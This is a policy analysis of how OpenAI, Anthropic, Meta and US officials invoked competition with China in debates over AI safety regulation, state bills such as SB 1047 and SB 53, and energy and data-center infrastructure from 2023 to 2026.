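The disagreement is about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Someone who is unsure has good reason to fear both Chinese dominance and extinction, and can warn about either without contradicting themselves. This is the best argument for continuity, because it explains how the same person could sincerely emphasize different dangers in 2023 and 2025.

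The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* brought the two groups together. Dan Hendrycks, whose center organized the extinction statement, wrote it with Schmidt and with Alexandr Wang, who told Trump that America must win the AI war. Rendall and colleagues quote its warning that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind a rival.

Biden's administration was also preoccupied with China. According to Transformer, Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with his senior officials "came back to China". A company that wanted to please Washington therefore had reason to mention China even before Trump won.

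### AI nationalism in the Senate hearings

Race language was also present in the Senate at the height of the extinction warnings. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held them in 2023 and 2024, beginning with the one at which Altman testified in May 2023. Leach sorted short passages into themes and found three beliefs that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. She calls the third belief "AI nationalism".

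At Altman's hearing, the Democratic senator Chris Coons said China wanted its AI to reinforce "the core values of the Chinese Communist Party", and asked how to promote AI that strengthened open societies. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, testified at a later hearing that the government had to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". At a hearing on election deepfakes, Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia, cautioned senators against adopting Chinese-style regulation.

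The belief that AI is inevitable also supports the race argument. Dally said "the AI genie is already out of the bottle," and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Blumenthal said he didn't think a pause would happen. If nobody can stop AI, senators can only influence who builds it and how, so the idea that America should build it first becomes attractive.

Leach's evidence shows that senators and witnesses were already using nationalist arguments while Democrats controlled the Senate and Altman was proposing licenses. It doesn't show that the hearings were mainly about a race. Her category is much broader than rivalry with China. It includes Altman's remark that new laws shouldn't stop innovation by small companies and open-source projects, which mentions no other country. Gupta was objecting to a style of regulation rather than asking the United States to speed up. Leach also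 chose representative passages instead of counting how often each theme came up, so her results can't be compared with the 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race".

### Altman's July 2024 op-ed

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", which said that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He argued that a lead over China would give the United States time to make AI safe. Four months later Amodei set out his entente strategy, which also depended on democracies staying ahead. Opponents of California's SB 1047 also used the race argument against the bill that year.

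On July 25 Altman published an op-ed in the Washington Post titled "Who will control the future of AI?" He said the choice was between a democratic AI led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one, and wrote, "There is no third option" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). He said American leadership was "far from guaranteed" and cited China's 2030 goal and Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner in AI would rule the world. He warned that if authoritarian governments took the lead, they would force companies to hand over user data and would build new cyberweapons.

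Altman asked for better security to stop hackers from stealing models, many more data centers and power plants, a clear policy on export controls and foreign investment, and new international institutions. These requests overlap heavily with what he told the Senate the following year.

| | May 2023 proposal | July 2024 op-ed | May 2025 written testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | None named | Authoritarian governments, including China and Russia | "An authoritarian" version of AI |
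| Main requests or themes | Coordination, inspections and limits on the most powerful systems | Security, infrastructure, trade policy and international institutions | Chips, energy and data centers |
| International oversight | An agency with powers to inspect | Several models, including a nuclear-style agency | No new oversight requested |

The op-ed is strong evidence that Altman's race framing predates Trump's victory. It also shows that his request for oversight had weakened since 2023, when he wanted something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect powerful AI projects. In the op-ed, according to the long extracts in Losey (2024), in *The Future of AI*, he called that "just one potential model". Another was ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses. A similar organization might set useful standards, but its role would be very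 different from an inspectorate's. A third option would link national AI safety institutes and create a fund to help countries that followed "democratic AI protocols" buy computing power.

GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* said Altman's argument in the op-ed was "not new", although his policy proposals were more detailed than before. The Center for AI Policy, a group that wanted Congress to require safe AI, welcomed his points on cybersecurity and export controls, but said in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024) that he had failed to address the full scope of the problem.

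The op-ed would have suited Biden's officials as well as Trump's, and Altman told Axios that OpenAI would "proudly work with whoever is the next president", though he could have been preparing for a Trump presidency. In December 2024, in a statement quoted by Losey, he said he was eager to support Trump's efforts "to ensure America stays ahead", which he had already argued for in the op-ed.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

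The race argument could still be wrong even though it predates the 2024 election. Chinese companies clearly compete with American ones to build better models, and the Chinese government has said that it wants to lead in AI. It is much less clear that Beijing is trying to build AGI first to gain lasting power over the United States. Even Aschenbrenner, in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI". He was predicting a Chinese effort that he did not think had fully begun.

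Chinese policy documents give the idea little support. The AI+ Initiative doesn't mention AGI. The five-year plan released in March 2026 does, but it says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", in Transformer's translation. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which spread through whole economies and gave no single country permanent control. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose" AI, so an official who uses it may mean something less dramatic than a reader in Washington would assume.

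Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Transformer reports that Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing AGI institute, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, think AGI must be able to act in the physical world. If they are right, a country could not win just by training larger language models. China also has fewer advanced chips and less capital to spend on them, so it makes sense for its companies to focus on efficiency and on using AI in industry.

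Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the two researchers who studied race rhetoric in 2018, concludes that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, write more cautiously that China "does not yet appear bent on racing" and isn't obviously doing so "at any rate in public". They also note that neither country has adopted the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and that the United States has allowed some sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China, which is odd if the two are in a race for survival. These sources are less independent than they look, because Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article.

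Some evidence points the other way. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. China's government could quickly adopt its companies' goal if it came to see AGI as decisive, and a secret program might not appear in its published plans.

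The technical gap may be small enough to make this worrying. Amodei estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek was seven to ten months behind American models. UTS (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, describes Huawei's Ascend 910C chip as comparable to top American products and says China accounts for more than 70 percent of the world's AI patent filings. The article cites the filings as evidence that China is ahead in applications, but they are a poor measure of progress toward AGI. A small gap shows that Chinese companies could compete for AGI if they had enough money and chips, not that their government has decided to.

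American leaders could reasonably prepare for a Chinese AGI program without proof that one exists, since waiting for proof might leave them too little time to respond. That risk justifies watching China closely and perhaps restricting its access to chips, but it is a weaker reason to dismantle safety rules at home, especially if announcing a race persuades Beijing to join one.

### What continuity would predict

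Race language was common before November 2024, which supports the view that the argument is older than the election. But until 2024, most of the people making the argument in public were not signatories of the extinction statement. Zuckerberg never gave extinction warnings, and Schmidt no longer ran Google when his commission reported. Altman reportedly used the race argument with intelligence officials in 2017, left it out of his May 2023 proposal, and built an op-ed around it in July 2024. If so, he returned to an old argument, but its age does not explain why he returned to it then.

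If leaders always held both concerns, as the continuity view claims, they should have kept warning about loss of control through 2025, even if less often or to smaller audiences. If the warnings nearly stopped and then returned suddenly in 2026, "a change of emphasis" would be a poor description. Even steady warnings wouldn't explain why Altman went from proposing licenses to opposing them, because he could have kept asking for licenses while talking about China.

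## State AI safety bills and the argument from national security

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have put binding safety rules on the most powerful AI models. OpenAI opposed it 11 weeks before Trump won the election, partly by citing national security and competition with China. Companies and officials have fought over state AI laws ever since, so readers can see which parts of the argument changed after the change of administration.

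### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Andrews, in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, gives its thresholds as $100 million spent on training a model or $10 million on modifying one. Lacourt (2024), in *Californian AI safety bill moving forward despite challenges*, lists the main duties in the version that legislators were considering that July:

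- Developers had to write a safety and security protocol and give "reasonable assurance" that their model posed no unreasonable risk of "critical harm".
- They had to be able to shut the model down completely.
- They had to report safety incidents to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and certify under penalty of perjury that they were obeying the law.

The bill defined critical harm to include mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million of damage. The definition also covered something close to loss of control, in which an AI system acting with little human supervision causes death, injury or property loss through an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill also protected whistleblowers, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

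Some opponents exaggerated what the bill would do. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, but the perjury clause concerned lying to the state. Brookings corrected another common claim, that developers would have to guarantee that no use of a model could end in catastrophe. Under the bill's text, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty".

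Wiener weakened the bill in August. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the amended version replaced the proposed state office with a nine-member board and gave other tasks to an existing agency. Developers still had to pay for outside audits, but they didn't have to follow the auditors' recommendations. The bill never required developers to get the state's permission before releasing a model, so it was less strict than the licensing system Altman had suggested to senators in 2023.

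### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta wrote

Opponents of the state bills tended to conflate two arguments. The first is that a patchwork of differing state laws burdens developers and weakens the country as a whole. This is a reason to have one set of rules, which could be as strict as California's. The second is about national security and has two versions. One is that federal agencies should handle dangers such as biological weapons. The other is that safety rules slow American developers and help China catch up, which would also be a reason to oppose strict rules from Congress.

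OpenAI used all of these. In an August 21 letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) said that AI's importance for "U.S. competitiveness and national security" meant the federal government should regulate frontier models. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, warned that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts. He preferred federal rules to "a patchwork of state laws" and wrote that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China". He was happy for states to legislate on deepfakes and biased hiring, and to help build data centers and power plants.

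Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right. Kwon did object to state agencies enforcing rules on weapons of mass destruction, but he named no duty that would slow OpenAI down, and he didn't say whether the company would accept the same duties from Congress. He listed three federal bills that OpenAI supported. One would strengthen the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, and the other two concerned AI education and computing power for researchers. As he described them, none put safety duties on developers. If OpenAI's only worry had been a patchwork of state laws, it could have asked Congress to copy Wiener's bill.

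On the same day, Amodei sent Governor Gavin Newsom a letter that reached a different conclusion. Anthropic (2024) now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. Amodei thought serious misuse of AI might be possible within one to three years, and he considered compliance feasible for companies like his. He agreed that in theory the federal government might be best placed to handle these dangers, but he doubted that Congress would act in time. Meanwhile, California could borrow from any guidance federal experts produced. His main worry was enforcement before any harm occurred, since the state attorney general could still ask a court to stop a developer. He did not mention China, although he published his entente strategy less than two months later.

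Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, had written to Wiener in June. He complained that the bill would "introduce regulatory fragmentation", which is the patchwork argument, but most of his letter was about other things. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes him saying that no benchmarks existed for the safety tests the bill required. He also argued that developers would stop releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, for fear of being blamed for what others did with them. After the bill passed, Meta again opposed it, saying it would "stifle AI development in California" (CalMatters, 2024). These objections concern California's economy and how Meta releases its models far more than national security.

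Other opponents talked about China more bluntly. Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent for a coalition of trade groups, used only the patchwork argument and called for "a national approach".

Democrats also made the competitiveness argument. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7 (House Science Committee, 2024). OpenAI quoted her warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California. Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill too.

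Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Fortune (2024) cited a YouGov poll in which nearly 80 percent of voters nationally supported it. According to the law firm Covington & Burling, he reasoned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Earlier that month he had also worried about open-source developers and California's competitiveness. But he wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress failed to act, so he did not accept OpenAI's claim that only the federal government should regulate frontier models.

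### From one bill to a ban on state laws

When Kwon wrote his letter, there were some federal rules to defer to, and he cited Biden's executive order as a sign that Washington was dealing with the risks. Trump revoked the order five months later. OpenAI kept asking for federal control, but in its March 2025 filing on the AI Action Plan it proposed a much weaker version, a "voluntary partnership" with the government, in a passage Abiri quotes.

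A more ambitious proposal followed on May 22, 2025, when the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Abiri notes that supporters warned the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium in June, arguing that it was too blunt and that Congress should set a transparency standard instead. On July 1, the Republican-controlled Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Much of the resistance came from people worried about children's safety and artists' rights rather than extinction. Still, the vote suggests that warnings about China do not guarantee a proposal's passage.

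In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom, again citing competition with China but asking for less than it had in 2024. It asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice for general AI models. OpenAI was now discussing how a California law should work rather than whether there should be one.

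By then Wiener had a new bill, SB 53. It required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, but it dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement and mandatory audits. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) records a 37–0 vote in the state Senate, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) lists three committee votes with none opposed. The Senate had passed SB 1047 by 32–1, so legislators' support changed less than the companies' attitude. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

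KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes a Meta spokesperson calling the law "a positive step". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, also praised the law while telling KQED that "federal standards remain essential to avoid a patchwork of state regulations". He evidently saw no conflict between that argument and supporting a state law in the meantime.

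In December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. She had cut back the legislature's version and brought it closer to California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result but asked for a federal law. That month Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. He also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states and called for federal legislation to override state laws. A president can't cancel a state law by himself, so the laws would stay in force unless Congress or the courts acted. In 2026 Illinois and California passed further AI laws that OpenAI or Anthropic supported.

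### The money

In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. According to Transformer, it raised more than $100 million to back candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Brockman gave as an individual, but he was helping to finance a campaign against the law's sponsor while OpenAI publicly welcomed the law.

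Meta set up two super PACs, one to influence AI policy in California and one to support candidates for state office. It also funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran advertisements about the race with China. The group's chief executive said that uncoordinated state laws would "only slow American innovation and give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Leading the Future, on the other side, had raised at least five times as much.

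### What changed with the government

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and mentioned China in doing so, before Trump won the 2024 election, so his victory can't explain either choice. OpenAI may well have been adapting to the politics of the time, since both choices suited a Democratic governor and Democratic members of Congress who were anxious about California's economy.

OpenAI's request changed more than its reasoning between the Biden and Trump administrations. It wanted federal regulation in place of one state's bill under Biden, then proposed voluntary arrangements under Trump, while the House tried to stop nearly all state rules for a decade. The new government allowed OpenAI to ask for much more, and it could justify doing so with the national security argument it had already used.

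Political adaptation doesn't explain the companies' later acceptance of state laws well, because they welcomed the RAISE Act in the same month that Trump ordered his officials to challenge such laws. The lighter burden of the later laws is a better explanation. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish and follow the kind of plans they already had, whereas SB 1047 threatened lawsuits and court orders. OpenAI's opposition seems to have depended more on how much a bill could hurt it than on who was president. However, no state considered an unchanged SB 1047 in 2025, so this was not tested directly.

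### Whether the rules would have helped China

The China argument counts against SB 1047 only if the bill would have added work that developers weren't going to do anyway, and that work would have slowed AI development, not just cost money. The argument also requires that Chinese developers would have avoided a similar delay and that the lost time would have mattered.

The added work looks modest. Anthropic pointed out that it, Google and OpenAI already had safety frameworks similar to the ones the bill required. The main additions were audits, legal exposure and a duty to be honest about their practices. If these cost a company $5 million, that would be 5 percent of the cost of the cheapest training run the bill covered, and a smaller share of the larger runs that were coming.

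Most of this work need not have delayed research either, because a company can train its next model while its staff finish testing the last one, although late sales leave it less money for training. A long delay was most likely if the attorney general persuaded a court to block a model, so Amodei's worry about court orders deserves more weight than general complaints about innovation. The law would still have covered companies that moved their headquarters out of California, as Lofgren feared some would, if they did business there.

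The China argument is stronger for open-source models. A developer can monitor use of a model on its own servers but not of one that others have downloaded, so legal responsibility for misuse might have made Meta release less. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Databricks, told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open-source models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the top six models on a ranking he had helped devise were already Chinese. California's governor vetoed the bill, and less than four months later DeepSeek released R1 as an open model. Chinese developers evidently didn't need SB 1047 to become competitive, though the law might have made Meta's position worse.

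Abiri recounts that Chinese developers have also faced binding regulations on generative AI since 2023, including security assessments, and that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months. But he writes that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standardized, and that Beijing had dropped a plan for blanket licensing before the rules took effect. The rules mostly cover political content and products offered to the public. The claim that Chinese companies operate without restraint is therefore false, but these rules are not evidence that China imposes anything like SB 1047's duties on dangerous capabilities.

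As for lost time, Abiri argues that leads in AI are too short to justify giving up safety rules. On Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. A supporter of deregulation could argue that short leads make delays more harmful. A two-month delay is trivial for a country three years ahead, but it is a quarter of an eight-month lead, which is within Amodei's January 2025 estimate. Short leads make a delay matter less only if nothing decisive happens while one country is ahead.

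Abiri goes further and argues that good rules often speed companies up. His evidence is mixed. The median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 to 9.9 months after Congress reformed the process, but that compares a slow regulator with a faster one rather than regulation with no regulation. He also presents a survey of institutional investors as early data on AI regulation, but the survey was about digital assets. He concedes that badly designed rules can do real damage, and cites estimates that the Dodd-Frank banking law cost American banks more than $50 billion a year.

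On this evidence, SB 1047 would probably have done little to help China catch up with the leading American companies, except possibly those that release open models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require less, so the national security argument against them is even weaker.

### A single federal rule

The case for federal rules doesn't depend on China. Companies offer the same frontier model in every state and can't easily train one version for California and another for Texas, so a large state that sets strict terms effectively makes policy for people who can't vote there. Federal agencies have classified intelligence about weapons and hostile governments that California's government lacks, and only the federal government can negotiate with other countries. States might also define the same incident differently and require separate reports on it, which would take up safety staff's time without making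 anyone safer.

These are good reasons for Congress to pass a safety law and then override the states, and OpenAI did call for mandatory national rules in September 2026. But they are much weaker reasons to override the states first. Wiener told startup founders in 2024 that he had no confidence the federal government would act. He also reminded them that technology companies had predicted an exodus when California passed its privacy law in 2018, and that the exodus never happened. New York's decision to move closer to California's model suggests states can limit the patchwork themselves, at least while only a few regulate frontier models.

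The House's moratorium would have removed state rules without putting federal safety duties in their place. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri argues against such deregulation on national security grounds alone, saying it would make the country less secure. In the near term, he expects cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation to spread more easily without disclosure rules and legal liability. Later, companies that skip safety evaluations could release models that help small groups make biological weapons. In the long run, he fears that countries racing each other will deploy AGI they can't control. He also argues that each country's deregulation gives its rivals a reason to deregulate.

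His argument is most convincing about dangers that don't depend on which country is ahead. If an American model helps a terrorist with a pathogen, it doesn't matter that the model is better than China's. His argument is less convincing about military power, because a Chinese lead could hurt the United States even if American companies tested their products carefully. American rules also protect people less if a Chinese open model offers the same dangerous help to anyone who downloads it. State legislatures can't fix that, and Congress can't either without an agreement that includes China.

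## Energy and data centers as a contest with China

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about SB 1047, but in 2025 both told the federal government that the United States needed much more electricity to stay ahead of China in AI. Both wanted permits, land, tax credits or loans to help supply it. Their proposals can help test whether companies talk about China most when they need money or permission to build.

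### Why AI needs so much power

In his written Senate testimony in May 2025, Altman claimed that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By that formula, each equal gain in intelligence multiplies the resources needed by the same factor, so if one gain takes ten times the resources, two take a hundred times. Power use still grows fast, but more slowly than that, because better chips and methods get more out of each unit of electricity.

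Anthropic's July 2025 report *Build AI in America* distinguishes training from inference, the use of a finished model. Developers train a leading model mostly inside one data center because the chips must be physically linked, so the power has to reach a single site. Answering one user's question takes very little power by comparison, and companies can spread that work over many smaller sites, but the total power needed grows as more people use AI.

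Anthropic expected to need a data center of 2 gigawatts (GW) to train a single model in 2027, and one of 5 GW in 2028. Five gigawatts is 5 million kilowatts. An average American home draws about 1.2 kilowatts, averaged over the year, so a data center running at 5 GW would use as much electricity as about 4.2 million homes:

5,000,000 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 4,200,000

America's largest nuclear plants produce at most about 4.5 GW.

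Anthropic thought the whole American AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told CNBC in 2024 that the industry would need about that much by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Blueprint’ Calls on US to ‘Act Big’ on AI*. Both estimates are uncertain, and Anthropic itself cited a 2023 forecast that AI would need 14 to 19 GW worldwide in 2028 and a later RAND forecast of 117 GW.

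### OpenAI's proposals before and after the election

OpenAI was already citing competition with China to argue for data centers in September 2024. *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024) describes a model 5 GW data center with 2 million AI chips, costing $100 billion, and predicts jobs and growth in 12 states, including Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. It also lists China's recent approval of 11 nuclear reactors, its AI pilot zones and its planned network of computing hubs. OpenAI claimed that $175 billion in global infrastructure funds would go either to American-backed projects or to Chinese-backed ones that would strengthen autocrats, and repeated Altman's line that "there is no third option". But investors had set that money aside for energy, telecommunications and utilities in general, so it could also have gone to projects unconnected to AI or to either country.

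The paper has few specific requests. Those came on November 13, eight days after Trump's victory, when Lehane spoke at an event in Washington whose transcript appears in CSIS's *Ensuring U.S. Leadership in AI* (2024). In the blueprint published that day, OpenAI (2024) warned that China was "building faster" and had added as much nuclear capacity in ten years as the United States had in forty. It proposed:

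- AI economic zones, in which states would get incentives to approve data centers, solar and wind farms, and reopened nuclear reactors more quickly;
- a transmission law as ambitious as the 1956 act behind the interstate highways, with new money and authority for power lines, gas pipelines and fiber-optic cable;
- "government backstops" for expensive energy projects, such as promises to buy the power, so that private investors would take less risk;
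- an AI alliance of countries in the Western Hemisphere to share capital, supplies and talent;
- use of the Navy's experience with small reactors to build civilian ones.

The September paper makes it unlikely that OpenAI invented this argument for Trump. The blueprint's support for wind and solar would have suited a Harris administration at least as well.

### Stargate

On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Altman stood beside him at the White House to announce Stargate, a company that would build data centers for OpenAI. Altman called it the "most important project of this era" (Goldman, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), Stargate intended to invest $500 billion over four years and would start deploying $100 billion immediately. The first investors were OpenAI, SoftBank, the software company Oracle, and MGX, an investment firm from the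 United Arab Emirates. SoftBank was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations.

OpenAI promised that Stargate would "secure American leadership in AI" and help protect national security, but it did not name China or ask the government for anything. Trump did name China, saying in remarks quoted in ITPro's *Stargate project* that "China's a competitor and others are competitors."

OpenAI's need for capital had grown a great deal since September. It had priced its model data center at $20 billion per gigawatt but later described Stargate as a $500 billion commitment for 10 GW, or $50 billion per gigawatt. The two estimates may not cover the same equipment, but at either price, no company of OpenAI's size could pay for Stargate out of its revenue.

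### Anthropic's report on power

Anthropic opened its July 2025 report by calling domestic AI construction "a national security and economic imperative". It wrote that China had added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States roughly a tenth as much. Chinese regulators typically issued construction permits in three to six months, while American power plants typically waited four to six years just for permission to connect to the grid. American companies had built only 55 miles of high-voltage lines in 2023, down from an average of 1,700 miles a year in the early 2010s. Anthropic said the United States should not copy China's approach to permits, which it thought let officials skirt environmental reviews.

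Anthropic mainly asked for federal land. A developer who builds on a military or Energy Department site doesn't need state or local zoning approval, and federal agencies can speed up the environmental review that replaces it. Anthropic also wanted federal authority over some transmission lines, loan guarantees for companies that make transformers and circuit breakers, and reserves of scarce equipment.

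As a last resort, it suggested that the president could use the Defense Production Act to make utilities connect the largest training centers. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* also proposed using the act, to give AI projects priority for turbines and transformers. Both proposals would have the government help AI companies with a law that Biden had used in 2023 to oversee them, by making developers report their safety tests.

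### The electron gap

OpenAI made its most detailed request in an 11-page letter to Michael Kratsios at the White House on October 27, 2025. In it, Lehane (2025) warned of an "electron gap". China had added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, more than a third of total US capacity, compared with 51 GW added in the United States. He asked for a national target of adding 100 GW a year, about double what the United States had added in 2024.

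To reach it, he wanted the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and grid equipment. He also requested grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers, a national reserve of copper and other materials, and faster environmental reviews. He asked Congress to shield companies from state laws on frontier AI safety if they volunteered to work with a federal testing center, though this request had little to do with electricity.

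Lehane praised Trump's AI Action Plan and used some of its vocabulary, writing that the new capacity would "fuel American AI dominance". He also wrote that Stargate had nearly 7 GW of planned capacity and was ahead of schedule on the 10 GW "we announced in January", although OpenAI's January announcement contained no figure for power.

OpenAI repeatedly used versions of this comparison. In June 2025, OpenAI (2025) cited China's approval of ten new reactors in its energy proposals. In a separate submission to the White House on science, it cited the 429 GW to argue that American researchers needed more computing power. In *Seizing the AI opportunity*, a public summary of the October letter, OpenAI wrote that "electrons are the new oil".

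### What the capacity figures measure

China did add far more power capacity than the United States. Anthropic's figures are close to OpenAI's, and the small difference for the United States may be because Anthropic left out batteries and other storage. But Lehane's percentages don't match his capacity figures. He wrote that China's 429 GW was more than half of global electricity growth, and that the United States contributed "51 GW, or 12%". If 51 GW were 12 percent of the world's new capacity, the world would have added 425 GW, less than China alone. The percentages probably describe growth in electricity use, not capacity.

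Capacity also measures a plant's maximum output rather than its actual output. Anthropic took its Chinese figure from a report about record additions of solar and wind power. If a solar farm averages 20 percent of its maximum output over a year and a nuclear plant averages 90 percent, then 100 GW of solar panels supply an average of 20 GW, while 100 GW of reactors supply 90 GW. Capacity figures therefore overstate how much electricity a country gains when it adds mostly solar.

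Neither company estimated how much of China's new power would go to AI. Most of it presumably serves factories, homes and transport. At its 2024 pace, China could add 50 GW of capacity in about six weeks, as much as Anthropic expected American AI to need by 2028. So electricity probably isn't holding Chinese AI companies back, and their shortage of advanced chips is a more likely obstacle.

Total power capacity is a poor measure of strength in AI. According to Anthropic, the United States accounts for almost half of the world's data center power use, despite adding far less capacity than China. In 2024, OpenAI ranked China second to the United States in computing capacity.

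The argument is stronger as a claim about the future. Chinese companies could expand quickly if they obtain enough good chips, while American companies might have chips but not enough power to run them. Anthropic's figures on transmission lines and waiting times suggest that this problem is serious. But it would be just as serious if China didn't exist, and a company short of power would want faster permits anyway. Latitude Media's *OpenAI pushes the White House to invest in the grid* also noted that adding 100 GW a year would mean more of what China had done for two decades, investing heavily in the industries that make electrical equipment, so American companies were asking their government to compete with China partly by imitating it.

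### What else the two companies asked for

Neither company warned of catastrophe in its main proposals on energy. Lehane came closest when he asked for legal clearance to test models for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers without first getting export licenses. In these documents, the companies presented AI as important, expensive and contested by China, but did not mention that the people building it thought it might escape their control.

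Both companies wrote about that danger elsewhere, Anthropic in Amodei's Paris statement and OpenAI on its website ten days after Lehane's letter. They differed more in the policies they attached to the same request for power. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic applauded faster permits and also asked for strict export controls and standards that would make developers more open about their work. OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation in return for protection from state safety laws.

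Anthropic's example shows that a company can use the China argument to get electricity without using it against safety rules. Its motives on this subject were not necessarily purer than other companies', since it also needed gigawatts of power and left its warnings out of the report in which it requested that power.

How the companies wrote about China does seem to have depended on whether they were asking the government for something. OpenAI named China and gave figures when it wanted officials to act, and left China out of the Stargate announcement, which contained no requests. The September 2024 paper is a partial exception because it discussed China at length without making detailed requests, though OpenAI presumably wrote it to prepare for later ones. Anthropic fits the pattern less well, because Amodei had worried about China gaining military power through AI well before his company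 asked for federal land.

### The dispute over a backstop

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the government might provide "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She soon withdrew the remark, writing on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments (Tangermann, *No Bailouts*).

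The next day David Sacks, the White House AI czar, ruled out a federal bailout. He wrote that the country had at least five major developers and "if one fails, others will take its place", according to Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025). The administration wanted to make permitting and power generation easier instead. A day later, Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) quoted unnamed officials saying much the same.

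Sacks had identified the weakness in OpenAI's case. If the goal is to keep America ahead of China, the government has a reason to help American AI companies in general, but not to save any particular one. Faster permits help all of them, while a loan guarantee mostly helps whoever has borrowed the most, and OpenAI had committed to spending nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years.

Altman wrote that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" and that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that made bad decisions. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States. His denial was narrower than it sounded, and Friar's remark, though clumsy, was not far from what OpenAI had already published. Two months earlier, in *Electrons Are Destiny*, OpenAI had supported loan guarantees "to allow AI companies to confidently purchase US-made chips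 at scale", partly because they would lower those companies' financing costs. The guarantees would therefore benefit OpenAI as well as chip factories. Nine days before Friar spoke, Lehane had also asked for a tax credit for AI data centers.

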